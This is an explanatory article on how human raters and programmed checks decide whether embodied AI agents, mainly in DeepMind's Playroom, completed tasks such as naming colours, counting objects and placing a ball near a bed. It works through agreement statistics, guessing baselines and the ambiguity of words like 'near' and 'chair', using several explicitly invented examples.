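# How human raters judge whether an embodied agent has completed a clearly defined task

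## What a rater is asked to decide

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, which may be a physical robot or an avatar in a simulated room or a video game. Researchers test such agents by giving them instructions in ordinary language and checking whether the agents carry them out. An episode is one recorded attempt at one instruction, from start to end, and a rater is a person who decides whether the episode succeeded or failed. Raters disagree about some of the instructions, even though many look easy to check, such as naming the colour of a chair, counting the balls, or putting the teddy bear near the bed.

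Much of the evidence on how raters judge comes from the Playroom, a simulated room that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built in a game engine. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) used it in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* to train and test agents that talk as well as act. Two players share the L-shaped room, which holds furniture, toys and household objects that the software rearranges for every episode. In one exchange, the first player received the prompt "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around, and typed "lift the plane which is in front of the dining table". The second player found a pink toy plane there and picked it up.

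The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. A human or an agent can fill either role. Human setters chose their own wording within the limits of the prompt, and pressed a key to end the episode once they were satisfied or were sure the solver had failed. Otherwise, the episode ended after two minutes.

A rater who later watches the plane episode decides whether the solver completed the task. The rating software could also record a graded score that varied over time. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, raters took too long to give graded scores and gave them inconsistently, so the team settled for a binary verdict and, for successes, a mark at the moment the solver first succeeded.

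### Code, recordings and live play

A programmed check is code that reads the simulator's state and decides, without a person, whether the agent succeeded. *EmbodiedEval* (2025), a benchmark for agents built on language models that also process images, makes its checks from predicates, small functions that return true or false for a given state. One task tells the agent to go to the kitchen, come back and report whether there are any extra cups. Its three predicates test whether the agent passed through the kitchen doorway, ended at its starting place and chose the right answer. The code uses exact positions that nobody could read off a screen, but it checks only what the programmer thought to include, and even a small condition can take a lot of programming. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a benchmark for handling objects in simulation, the check that an agent poured exactly twice tracks the bottle's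 height, tilt and position relative to the receptacle.

Some instructions don't correspond to any state that a simulator records. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the first paper on DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA, gives the example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". For these instructions, researchers have raters judge the episode afterwards from a video, which they can skip back and forth through. Playroom raters saw the player's first-person view and the typed messages. They could replay the second in which a ball touched the bed, but they could not turn the camera, so a rater checking a count of chairs could not see behind the wardrobe if the solver had never looked there.

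In live evaluation a person instructs the agent in real time, usually as the setter. This person can walk over and look and, unlike any later rater, knows what the instruction was supposed to mean, but cannot rewind. Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, found that people drift towards easier instructions when the agent is weak, and that the same person's scores vary from session to session. Live episodes can also be judged afterwards. In the 2020 trials, human setters played with the agents, and raters then judged the solver's side of each episode from the recording.

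### Scripted probe tasks

The Playroom team wrote six scripted probe tasks for very standard requests. Each of these tests has a fixed form of instruction and a programmed check.

| Task | Fixed form | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | The agent comes within 1 metre of X inside 30 seconds |
| Lift | Lift an X | The agent raises an X above 1 metre without first picking up anything else |
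| Position | Put an X near a Y | An X comes within 1 metre of a Y |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | The first reply is on the list of accepted colours |
| Existence | Is there an X in the room? | The first reply is the correct yes or no |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | The first reply is the correct number, from zero to five |

Every task except Go had a two-minute limit. The instruction appeared after a random delay of up to ten seconds, in a freshly shuffled room, and the team typically ran an agent through 1,000 episodes of each task to estimate its success rate. To guard against lucky scores, the answer in the existence task is yes in about half the rooms, so an agent that always replies "yes" is right only about half the time. In the counting task, zero, one and two are the most common answers, so its scores need to be compared with those of an agent that cannot see.

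Each row of the table contains a decision that ordinary language leaves open, such as the choice of one metre. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* makes the same point about lifting, where the programmer must set a height and perhaps vary it with the object. It adds that a question such as "what are you looking at right now" is especially hard to score with code.

To learn what a good score would be, the team had people play the probe tasks under the agents' conditions, without telling them whether they had succeeded. Their scores ranged from 65% on positioning to 93% on lifting. Some of the failures were surely due to carelessness, but *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives another reason, which is that the players' own sense of when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition. Suppose a player sets a ball down 1.2 metres from the bed, considers that near,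 and stops. The code records a failure because the ball is more than one metre away, but without feedback the player has no way to discover that rule. The human baseline therefore includes both slips and honest differences over what a word means, and an agent that reaches it has matched people who did not know the rule. The baseline also does not measure raters, because none took part.

### What "expert" can mean

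Papers on agent evaluation often call their human participants experts, and the word covers at least three different things.

"Expert" can mean someone skilled at the task itself. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the average human's success rate on its set of Playroom scenarios is roughly 73%, while "expert humans" can come close to 100%. These experts handle the controls well and read the instruction properly. The evidence for their skill is their own success rate, but the paper does not include the data behind it.

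A rater's expertise can mean experience in the environment. The judges of SIMA's recordings were "game experts", which *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* defines as people who had played the game for at least 16 hours. Such a judge will recognise the right ore or menu, but hours of play don't guarantee accurate verdicts.

It can also mean training in the rating rules. SIMA's judges had to fail an episode if the agent did something irrelevant before completing the task, a rule nobody could learn by playing. In the 2022 Playroom work, raters were told to mark whichever came first, a success or a failure, and the team mixed in reference episodes, whose correct verdict it already knew, to track the raters' accuracy. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this last one directly concerns whether a person's verdicts are right.

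Contractors did most of the Playroom rating. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* recruited its participants through Google's internal labelling platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate, which by itself does not make them experts in any of these senses. The paper also refers to "expert" trajectories in training, but in imitation learning an "expert" is whoever the agent copies. Here the experts were ordinary participants, and their trajectories included clumsiness and typing errors.

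### Four measures on one set of ratings

Researchers describe the reliability of raters with a few standard numbers, which can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each watch the same 100 episodes, and most of the attempts succeed. This is usual when people perform the tasks. In the data the Playroom team used to train an automatic evaluator, raters marked 93.27% of human episodes as successful.

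| Episodes | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | success | success | success | success |
| 3 | failure | success | failure | failure |
| 2 | failure | success | success | success |
| 3 | success | failure | failure | failure |
| 2 | success | failure | success | success |

Raw agreement is the share of episodes on which two raters give the same verdict. Ana and Ben agree on 90 out of 100 episodes, so their raw agreement is 90%.

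The majority label is the verdict most raters of an episode gave, and researchers use it as a stand-in for the truth. Here the majority labels are 94 successes and 6 failures. An odd number of raters avoids ties. The Playroom team sometimes had an even number and counted a tie as a failure. *SIMA 2* (2025), on the successor to SIMA, cites disagreement among raters as the reason for collecting five ratings of every video.

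Ana's verdicts match the majority label in 95 of the 100 episodes. That sounds excellent until one imagines a rater who marks everything as a success without watching, and who scores 94. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by taking the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, and averaging the two. Ana got 92 of the 94 successes right (97.9%) but only 3 of the 6 failures (50%), which gives her a balanced accuracy of 73.9%. The rater who never watched gets 50%. Even Ana's figure is a little generous, because her own vote helped to form the label that she is marked against. (In the real Playroom data, individual verdicts matched the majority roughly nine times in ten.)

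Cohen's kappa compares two raters and corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater marked successes and failures at their usual rates but ignored what was on the screen. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 90% of episodes, and each marks 95% as successes. By chance they would both say "success" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say "failure" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

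In the table, Ana and Ben never agree on a failure. All their agreement comes from the 90 easy successes, so it is no evidence that either can recognise a failed attempt. If the set had contained 45 agreed successes and 45 agreed failures, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.8.

This happens with real ratings too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, one set of quality scores has exact agreement of 78.6% and a kappa of −0.11. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives a milder case, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.375. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates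 chance agreement as if raters had assigned every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when nearly all the cases are alike.

Gwet's alternative, a coefficient called AC1, estimates chance differently and comes to 0.89 for Ana and Ben. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which some researchers recommend AC1 for skewed data because it is more stable, while Vach and Gerke object that it rests on a different model and so cannot simply replace kappa. For judging agents, Kraemer's position seems stronger. Raters are hired to tell failures from successes, and a coefficient of 0.89 is misleading for two people who never found the same failure. But with so few failures, kappa is also unreliable because one shared failure more or less changes it a lot, and the plain table of counts is more informative than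 either coefficient.

### Error and ambiguity

None of these measures shows why two raters disagreed. Suppose the instruction was to lift the red plane, the solver lifted a red rocket, and Ben marked a success because he had looked away at the wrong moment. This is rater error, because there was a right answer and Ben missed it. Now suppose the instruction was to put the ball near the bed, and the ball lies a metre and a half away. Ana and Ben both watched carefully, but Ana says failure and Ben says success. This is ambiguity, because the success criterion, the condition that must hold for the task to count as done, does not determine which of them is right. The Playroom team named both causes of disagreement in 2020 but did not try to separate them.

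An instruction can also be ambiguous about which object it refers to. One human setter in the Playroom looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. The team counted this as a success because the keyboard fitted the words, though the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* sorts doubtful verdicts into plain mistakes, ambiguity, and an intermediate category it calls rigidity. A rigid rater fails a solver because one plant in a row of potted plants lies on its side, or because the solver typed an unnecessary message. The first verdict is an error if fallen plants count under the rating rules, but if the rules don't cover them, the rater has filled the gap with a personal standard.

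A second viewing, or four more raters, will catch most lapses of attention, because different people seldom look away at the same moment. More raters do not help in the same way when the question is whether a ball a metre and a half from the bed is "near" it. They will produce a majority label, perhaps a stable one, but it records how most people use the word. The way to make the verdicts agree is to specify a distance before anyone starts rating.

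## Naming a colour and counting objects

A question about colour or number seems to leave less room for disagreement than a request to put one thing near another, because the solver types a word that is either right or wrong. In the Playroom's colour, existence and counting probes, the question is about a movable object or a piece of furniture, and the episode ends as soon as the solver types something. The programmed check scores a correct reply as one and anything else, including no reply before time runs out, as zero.

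The first message ends the episode, so nobody can revise an answer. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* applied the same rule when raters judged recordings, requiring the solver's first message to be correct and cutting each recording five seconds after it. Raters missed little, since more than 95% of the human episodes with a typed reply ended within those five seconds anyway. Without the rule, an agent could name the right colour without looking, by listing all ten colours in the Playroom. But the rule also fails a solver who types "two", finds a third ball around the corner and types "three", as a helpful person would.

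### The 2020 scores and guessing

The team published these success rates in 2020, all with standard errors below three percentage points.

| Solver | Colour | Existence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| Best agent overall | 57% | 72% | 28% |
| Plain imitator | 18% | 59% | 27% |
| Plain imitator without vision | 14% | 56% | 28% |

The plain imitator learned only by copying recordings of people. The best agent had further training, including practice episodes with another agent. The agent in the last row received the words of the question but no images, so its scores show how well an agent can do by guessing.

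Random guessing should be right about 50% of the time on existence questions and 10% of the time on colour questions, which have ten possible answers. Counting questions have six possible answers, from zero to five, so a guess would be right 17% of the time if all six were equally common. The agent without vision scored 28% because zero, one and two are the correct answer more often than the rest.

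Suppose, as an invented example, that the true number is zero in 30% of rooms, one in 30%, two in 20%, three in 10%, four in 5%, and five in 5%. Without looking at the room, a solver who always types "one" is right 30% of the time. One who guesses at random, giving each number as often as it occurs, is right 23.5% of the time (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²).

So the best agent's 28% on counting is no evidence that it could count. It doesn't prove that the agent couldn't, because the agent may have been good at recognising a single ball and so poor at larger numbers that the average came out the same. To find out, one would calculate the success rate separately for each true number and then average the six rates, similar to balanced accuracy. A solver who always types "one" would get 100% when the true number is one and 0% for the other five numbers, which averages to 17%.

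The agent trained only by imitation scored barely higher than a version without vision on any of the three questions, so in learning to answer, it had probably learned mostly which answers people tend to give. Extra training, which included deciding whether an object such as a yellow duck was in view, helped with colour. An imitation agent with this training reached 43% on colour but only 34% on counting, and no other agent in the comparison did better at counting.

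Using human judges does not remove the problem. In the team's 2022 evaluation, where raters watched recordings, an agent without vision again did reasonably well on questions but failed almost completely at instructions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* attributes this to the same causes, namely that some answers are common and the lists of possible replies are short. A rater who sees one episode with a correct "two" cannot tell whether the agent types "two" in every room. The team was stricter with setters in 2020. If a setter asked for the blue teddy bear without first looking round the room, raters were to mark a failure even if there was a blue teddy bear there. The probe code has no similar requirement for solvers, so a lucky guess at the count can pass.

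The human scores are harder to explain. People lost 27 points on colour, 20 on existence and 15 on counting, and the paper does not break down the reasons by task. It is odd that people did worse on existence than on counting, because anyone who can count the balls correctly can also tell whether there are any. Part of the five-point gap may be chance, and the two tasks may have asked about different mixes of objects. The evidence is better on the kinds of mistake and dispute these questions produce.

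### Where one colour ends and the next begins

Objects in the Playroom come in aquamarine, blue, green, magenta, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. Magenta and pink are separate entries in the simulator's list, as different as red and green, but people do not divide colours so evenly. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic research by Berlin and Kay, who asked people to name coloured chips and concluded that speakers organise colour into eleven basic categories: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Speakers agree most on strong, typical examples and less on washed-out and in-between shades.

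Eight of the Playroom's ten object colours have a basic name. The exceptions are aquamarine, which lies between blue and green, and magenta, which some people call pink and others purple. Players also used colour names that are not among the ten. The team built the agents' vocabulary mostly from the words players used most often in the game, and it includes cyan, teal, turquoise, lavender, violet, peach and cream.

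A program that compares words therefore has to decide which words mean the same colour. The colour probe does this with its set of accepted answers. For a separate measure of whether setters were talking about objects actually in the room, the team converted colour words to standard ones, such as "turquoise" to "blue". This conversion can fail in the Playroom, where aquamarine is a separate colour. If a setter calls an aquamarine chest turquoise, the program will look for a blue chest and find none, unless it also treats aquamarine as blue.

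Human setters scored 87% on this measure. The team attributed the shortfall to people using colour words that were missing from its dictionary. The same problem probably contributed to their lower score of 73% on the colour probe, but the published scores do not show by how much.

Raters have the same trouble without any word list. When the team reviewed failed episodes from the Playhouse, its later environment with several rooms, disputes about colour were mostly over shades of pink or off-white. Pink and white are both basic categories, so a familiar name is not enough to prevent a dispute unless the shade is also typical.

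In an invented episode with a magenta armchair, the accepted answers are "magenta" and "purple". The solver walks up to the chair and types "pink".

- The programmed check records a failure, because "pink" is not on the list.
- A careful rater pauses the recording where the chair fills the screen, decides that most people would call it pink, and marks a success.
- A hurried rater looks only at the last frame, in which the solver has already turned towards an orange chair, and marks a failure.

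Anyone who used the code to measure raters' accuracy would rank the hurried rater above the careful one, because the hurried rater agrees with the code. But the hurried rater judged the wrong chair, while the careful rater disagrees with the code only about what to call a colour. The team could settle which words count beforehand by showing a group of people each colour as it looks on screen and accepting every word that, say, at least a fifth of them use. Dropping magenta from the palette would be simpler, but it would make the agent's world easier than the one people live in.

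Accepting a longer list of colour words matters more now that agents use more of them. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested small open vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The models' names matched people's for 83% to 100% of 111 typical colour chips. On the full set of 330 chips they matched for 64% to 83%, though there the models were compared with mathematical models of human colour naming, not with people directly. In a larger test, each model named 957 plain patches of colour 100 times each. GLM4.1V used "blue" for a wide range of blues, while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" and "dark blue". About half of Qwen2.5's replies fell outside the 21 names that all the models shared. A check that accepts only "blue" would penalise Qwen2.5 for being more precise.

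The models also sometimes gave the same patch different names on repeated attempts. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one patch on all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had only two. One recorded answer about a chair's colour is therefore weak evidence of what such a model will answer next time. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 57% from 2020, because a plain patch has no shadows and the model doesn't have to find the right armchair first.

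### What belongs in the count

Numbers don't blend into each other as colours do, but a solver who counts must still decide which objects to include. The Playroom has chairs, armchairs and stools as separate types. If a room has two chairs and an armchair, "How many chairs are there in the room?" could reasonably be answered with two or three, and the programmed check will accept the number that fits how the programmer grouped the types. Basketballs and footballs are also separate types, yet nearly everyone would count both as balls.

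Written rules can remove some of this doubt. *CompareBench* (2025), a test of how models compare quantities in images, includes 2,000 counting questions that share one instruction: count every clearly identifiable example, include objects that are partly hidden or cut off by the edge if they are still recognisable, leave out reflections, and reply with a single whole number. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt test of spatial reasoning, instead dropped kinds of object that people might count differently, such as shoes, presumably because a pair can be one thing or two. Raters could disagree about the Playroom's headphones for the same reason.

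### What the rater cannot see

The rule about partly hidden objects works for a photograph because the question covers only what is in the picture. A question about objects "in the room" also covers those out of view. The Playroom is L-shaped, its two longest walls are six to ten metres long, and the corner blocks the view from one arm into the other. Two to six small objects lie on the floor and another two to six on the furniture. The code has the true number, but a rater sees only what the solver happened to look at.

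The rater sees only part of the recording. The team removed everything before the setter's question, reasoning that the solver had nothing to do until then. But setters took 26 seconds on average to pose a task. A solver who wandered about during that time may have noticed a ball behind the wardrobe and later counted it from memory. To a rater watching the shortened recording, this correct answer looks like a guess.

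A recording that shows three balls proves that the answer "two" is wrong, but one that shows two balls confirms that answer only if it covers the whole room. Similarly, in the existence task, a single sighting proves a "yes", but confirming a "no" requires a complete search. Raters who judge by what is on the screen will therefore tend to accept counts that are too low and to accept "no" too easily. In the Playhouse review, the main sources of ambiguous episodes were colour and objects that stayed out of sight unless the player explored. The reviewers attributed 15 of the 100 failures they examined to ambiguity.

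Suppose two chairs stand in the long arm of the room and a third is round the corner. The setter asks how many chairs there are. The solver looks down the long arm and types "two".

- The programmed check records a failure, because there are three.
- A hurried rater sees two chairs, reads "two" and marks a success.
- A careful rater also finds two chairs, then notices that the solver never looked round the corner, and concludes that the recording cannot settle the matter.

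The rating form has no box for the careful rater's conclusion. She can mark a success because the answer fits everything on the screen, or a failure because the solver did not search, and an equally careful colleague may choose differently. Adding raters doesn't help, because five people watching the same recording could all mark a success and be wrong. Unlike in the armchair episode, a fact would settle the dispute here, the existence of the third chair, but the raters don't have it. They would need the simulator's count or a plan of the room, and could then concentrate on questions that need human judgement, such as whether a stool is a chair. In a physical room, somebody would have to count the chairs and write down the number before the episode began.

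People also miscount things that are in plain view. For *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) made short videos of identical cubes or spheres on a white floor, filmed by a turning camera that brought every object into view at some point. Twenty people saw ten frames from each of 104 videos and gave the exact number 90.8% of the time. The videos showed between 5 and 50 objects, and accuracy fell gradually as the number rose. Counting to five should be easy, so the Playroom players' 15% error rate probably had more to do with haste, unseen corners and unclear categories than with counting itself, though the two settings are too different to be sure.

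### Counting by newer models

The 2020 counting scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Chapus and colleagues ran 16 vision-language models on 2,600 of their videos. With five objects, the top of the Playroom's range, GPT-5.4 was exactly right 95% of the time and Gemini-3.1-pro 93%. But GPT-5.4 fell to 7% at twenty objects, and Gemini-3.1-pro stayed below 20% for every number from eighteen upwards. Gemini-3.1-pro had the best overall score, 27.6%. This is almost the same as the 2020 agent's score, but their videos covered a far harder range of numbers, all equally common, so guessing would rarely be right.

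Other work also finds that models start to struggle at about five objects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises recent evaluations in which models recognised objects well but struggled to give exact counts beyond the few that a person takes in at a glance. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports particular difficulty when a picture mixes several types of object that differ in size and colour. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested seven models under controlled conditions and found them highly sensitive to the type of object, the layout and the presence of distracting objects. A Playroom floor has all of these complications, so 95% on plain cubes would probably not carry over to it. An embodied agent also has to search the room before it counts. These tests leave out that search, and the models in the cube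 videos could not walk round a corner to check.

Models still guess. LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, came second in the cube test with 26.8%. Five numbers (10, 12, 20, 30 and 50) made up 80% of its answers. It was right on 95% of the videos with twenty objects and on none of those with forty, because it never answered "forty". A rater who saw only the videos with twenty objects would have concluded that it counts very well.

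Tests with lopsided answers hide this kind of behaviour, and such tests are common. Chapus and colleagues examined nine earlier video benchmarks and found that the three most common answers accounted for between 45% and 93% of the videos. *ReVSI* found that "2" is the right answer to 53% of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, an established test of spatial reasoning from video. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a program that predicts VSI-Bench answers without any images, using the wording of the question and statistics such as the usual count for the object named. A good score for such a program suggests that the questions can be answered without watching the video.

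A model can also guess an answer from prior knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, to test whether models would count what was shown or repeat the usual number. In one of its examples, a model identifies a chicken and infers that it has two legs. For an ordinary chicken this answer is correct, and a rater would rightly mark it as a success.

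The remedy is to choose episodes so that guessing the usual answer rarely succeeds. Chapus and colleagues used 100 videos for each number, and the altered logos make the usual answer wrong. People who set tasks by asking whatever comes to mind in a sparsely furnished room will mostly ask about objects of which there are only one or two. Even if raters judged every one of those episodes correctly, the agent's success rate would not be evidence that it can count.

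## Placing, lifting and approaching objects

A request to move something usually produces no typed answer to check, so the verdict depends on where things are and what the solver did with them. Three of the six Playroom probes (Position, Lift and Go) cover such requests. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives their rules in an appendix, and the one-metre limits are only part of them.

For "Put an X near a Y", the software first checks that no object of type X is already within one metre of any object of type Y. It then compares their positions at every time step and ends the episode with a score of one as soon as any X is within one metre of any Y.

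In "Lift an X", picking up the wrong type of object immediately ends the episode with a score of zero, so the height limit matters only if the first object the agent picks up is the right type.

The target of "Go near the X" can also be a landmark such as a door. The delay before the instruction counts towards the 30-second limit, so the agent may have only 20 seconds to get there.

### The scores from 2020

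| Solver | Go | Lift | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 93% | 65% |
| Best agent | 69% | 79% | 37% |
| Plain imitator | 35% | 13% | 14% |
| Plain imitator without language | 19% | 4% | 12% |
| Plain imitator without vision | 17% | 0% | 2% |

These scores are too old to show what agents can do now, but the lower rows show how easy it is to satisfy each rule by accident. The agent without language never received the instruction, yet it passed 19% of the approaching episodes. Part of the reason is the size of the room. An L-shaped room with outer walls of eight metres and arms four metres wide has 48 square metres of floor, and the circle within a metre of a small object covers 3.1 of them, or 6.5%. Furniture leaves less open floor, and the agent has at least 20 seconds to wander. It may also start beside the target, since the appendix mentions a check on starting distances only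 for placing.

In the placing task, putting any X near any Y counts as success, and the agent without language passed 12% of the time. The plain imitator, which did receive the instruction, passed 14% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In a simpler test of putting a named object on the bed, the team concluded that this kind of agent picked up objects at random and put them on the bed. Lifting is harder to pass by luck because lifting a wrong object ends the episode.

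On a scale where 0 is the score without language and 100 is the human score, the best agent scores 77 on approaching, 84 on lifting and 47 on placing.

People also did worst on placing, which is surprising because the rule is lenient. A person who failed never had an X within a metre of a Y in two minutes, even while carrying it. Dropping the object or leaving it at an awkward angle cannot explain that. More likely, players gave up, ran out of time, took the wrong kind of object, or set the right one down at a distance they considered near but that exceeded the code's one-metre limit. The published scores do not distinguish between these reasons.

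By 2022 the team had many more agents to compare. It ranked them by their scores on all the probes and by live evaluation, and the two rankings matched only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order). *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the probes were least useful for telling the better agents apart.

### Four attempts to put a ball near the bed

The four invented episodes below all begin with the instruction "put a ball near a bed", in a room with one ball and one bed. Distances are measured from the edge of the bed.

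| What the solver does | Programmed check | Reasonable rater |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the ball past the bed, 60 cm away at the closest, and never lets go | Success | Failure |
| Sets the ball down 1.2 m from the bed and stops | Failure | Could go either way |
| Rests the ball against the bed, but it falls away and rolls to a spot 1.5 m off | Success | Probably failure |
| Leaves a book by the bed, then fetches the ball and puts it there too | Success | Success, unless the rules penalise the book |

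"Put" ordinarily includes letting go, so most people would fail the solver who only carries the ball past. The code passes this solver and stops the episode as soon as the ball comes within a metre, so a recording of the probe can't show whether the solver was about to set the ball down or keep walking. To compare the code with raters on this point, the team would have to keep the simulator running after the score is final.

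The code is at least as lenient as the rater in every case except the ball at 1.2 metres. These cases don't show whether a score of 37% is too high or too low overall, because nobody has published how often each kind of episode occurs.

### Any moment or the final state

An episode in which a ball touches the bed and then rolls away counts as a success if the criterion has to hold only at some moment, but not if it has to hold at the end. For the 2020 ratings, the team applied the same principle as the code and counted an episode as a success if a rater had marked success at any point in it.

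Counting a placement as a success even if the agent later undid it was probably fairer to the agents. A human setter usually ended the episode soon after the solver succeeded. When the team replayed a setter's recorded instruction to an agent, nobody was there to end the episode, so it ran for two minutes. An agent that put the ball by the bed early on had plenty of time to pick it up again, while human solvers seldom did.

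Still, people who ask for something to be put somewhere usually want it to stay there, most clearly when one object has to go on top of another. In the team's 2022 review of failed attempts by people, the reviewers blamed the players' imprecision when objects fell off because they hadn't been balanced properly. By that standard, the attempt failed even if the object was briefly in the right place.

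A better rule for placing would require the solver to let go of the object and the object to stay within the required distance for, say, three seconds. A solver who only carried the ball past the bed would fail, as would one whose ball rolled straight off. A solver who picked the ball up again a minute later would still pass.

The code and the rater can also disagree because of time limits. The placing probe allows two minutes, but raters in 2020 saw at most 60 seconds of each recording after the instruction, because more than 95% of human episodes had finished by then. If an agent took 80 seconds to place the ball, the code would record a success that the rater never saw.

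Cutting the recording five seconds after the solver's first message works for questions, but the team mentions no exception for instructions. If a solver typed "ok" before fetching the ball, the recording could have ended before the solver reached the bed.

### The wrong object first

A solver who picks up a book by mistake, puts it back and then lifts the teddy bear gets zero on the lifting probe, although the placing probe does not penalize the same mistake. The stricter rule makes sense because without it, an agent that understood no nouns could pass by lifting everything in the room in turn until it reached the teddy bear. The same strategy can work in the placing probe within the two-minute time limit.

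Human raters don't need such a blunt rule, because they can see whether the solver is trying everything or has made one slip, but their instructions may still decide the verdict. A rater who has to mark the first success will pass a solver that brings the book and then the ball. In 2022, raters had to mark a failure if it came before the success, so under that rule the verdict depends on whether fetching the book counts as a failure or just a detour. It would make sense to forgive the solver for pushing a chair out of the way or putting a book straight back, and to penalise it for leaving a book on the floor by the bed. Raters can apply that distinction consistently only if it is written down.

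The code also identifies objects only by type and doesn't check which one moved. If the instruction is "put a mug near a teddy bear", a solver can pass by carrying the teddy bear to the mug. Someone who wanted the teddy bear to stay where it was would call this a failure. If the room has two mugs, either one counts, which is fine for "a mug" but not for "the mug I was just using".

### Plants on their sides

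None of the three probes checks which way up an object is. This hardly matters for a ball, but rigid raters rejected potted plants that were lying on their sides.

The 2022 review examined a random sample of 100 episodes played by people and marked as failures. The reviewers attributed 15 of these failures to rigidity, including the penalties for unnecessary messages. If the sample is typical, rigidity lowered the human score of about 73% by only about four percentage points (15% of the remaining 27%). The sample does not show how often other raters were too lenient, because it included no episodes marked as successes.

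The strict raters have a reasonable argument for requiring the plants to be upright. In a real room, a plant on its side spills soil on the carpet, and anyone who asked for a row of plants would want them upright. But the simulated plants have no soil, and the word "row" describes where things are in relation to each other. The plants should be upright if the test is meant to predict how useful a household robot would be, but they don't need to be if it tests whether the agent knows what a row is.

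Failing a solver for the unnecessary messages is harder to defend. A solver who types "done" after moving the ball has still moved it, and people who work together often say such things. A rater who finds the messages annoying could record that separately.

### How near is "near"?

The code also sets a threshold for lifting. It requires a metre, although most people would agree that a teddy bear 80 centimetres off the floor has been lifted. If the code measures from the floor, merely grabbing a mug on a shelf higher than a metre could count as lifting it. Raters have little difficulty judging lifting, because they can see whether the object has left its support. "Near" has no such visible boundary, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses it as its example of a word that people may disagree about.

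Even a fixed limit of one metre is incomplete without specifying which two points to measure between, and the published rule does not specify them. If a ball 20 centimetres across touches the foot of a bed two metres long, the distance between their edges is zero, but the distance between their centres is 1.1 metres. If the code measured between centres, it would count this placement as a failure. This could explain some of the failures among human players, though nothing published confirms it.

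Software often measures the distance between objects' centres. *Spatial Reasoner* (2025), a system for extended-reality applications, compares this distance with a preset threshold and classes anything beyond it as "far". It therefore treats every pair of objects as either near or far, though people often describe objects as neither.

Limited but consistent evidence suggests that people judge how close objects are by their edges rather than their centres. *IDEALI* (2022), a study on locating connected devices, compared an algorithm's answers with those of ten people who judged how close five objects were to things around them. The algorithm matched 32 of the people's 155 answers when it measured between centres, and 69 when it measured between edges. When the study also included cases in which people gave no answer, and treated anything beyond 1.2 metres as too far away to be a useful reference,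 the match was 55% for centres and 63% for edges, which still left more than a third of cases unmatched.

Object size matters as well. *A Spoken Dialogue System for Spatial Question Answering* (2019), which describes a system that answers questions about toy blocks, gives a measure that divides the distance between two objects' centres by their sizes, so that touching cubes or spheres score 1. Two 20-centimetre balls with centres a metre apart would score 5. Playroom objects come in three sizes, so a metre can be a wide gap between small toys but a narrow one between pieces of furniture.

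The system also considers surrounding objects. It scores nearness from 0 to 1, and its designers treat 0.55 as ambiguous, but the system can still call two blocks with that score relatively near if no other block is as close. Similarly, a ball 1.2 metres from the bed may seem near it in an empty corner, but less so if a chair is right beside the ball. *Geo-referencing Place from Everyday Natural Language Descriptions* (2017), which turns descriptions of places into map positions, uses a distance for "near" that increases with the size of both the reference object and the surrounding area. The paper deals with places rather than rooms, but the Playroom also varies in size. Its longest walls range from six to ten metres, while the limit for "near" stays at one metre.

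A better formula could account for all of this but still would not match every listener, because people who look at the same ball and bed can disagree about how close the two must be. Here are invented answers from ten people who see the ball at six distances.

| Distance from the bed | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who call it near | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

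With a limit of one metre, the code's verdict differs from the answers of one person at 0.8 metres, three at 1.0, five at 1.2 and two at 1.5, which is 11 of the 60 answers. Raising the limit to 1.3 metres changes the verdict at 1.2 metres from failure to success, but it still differs from five people's answers there, so the total stays at 11. No other limit gives a lower total.

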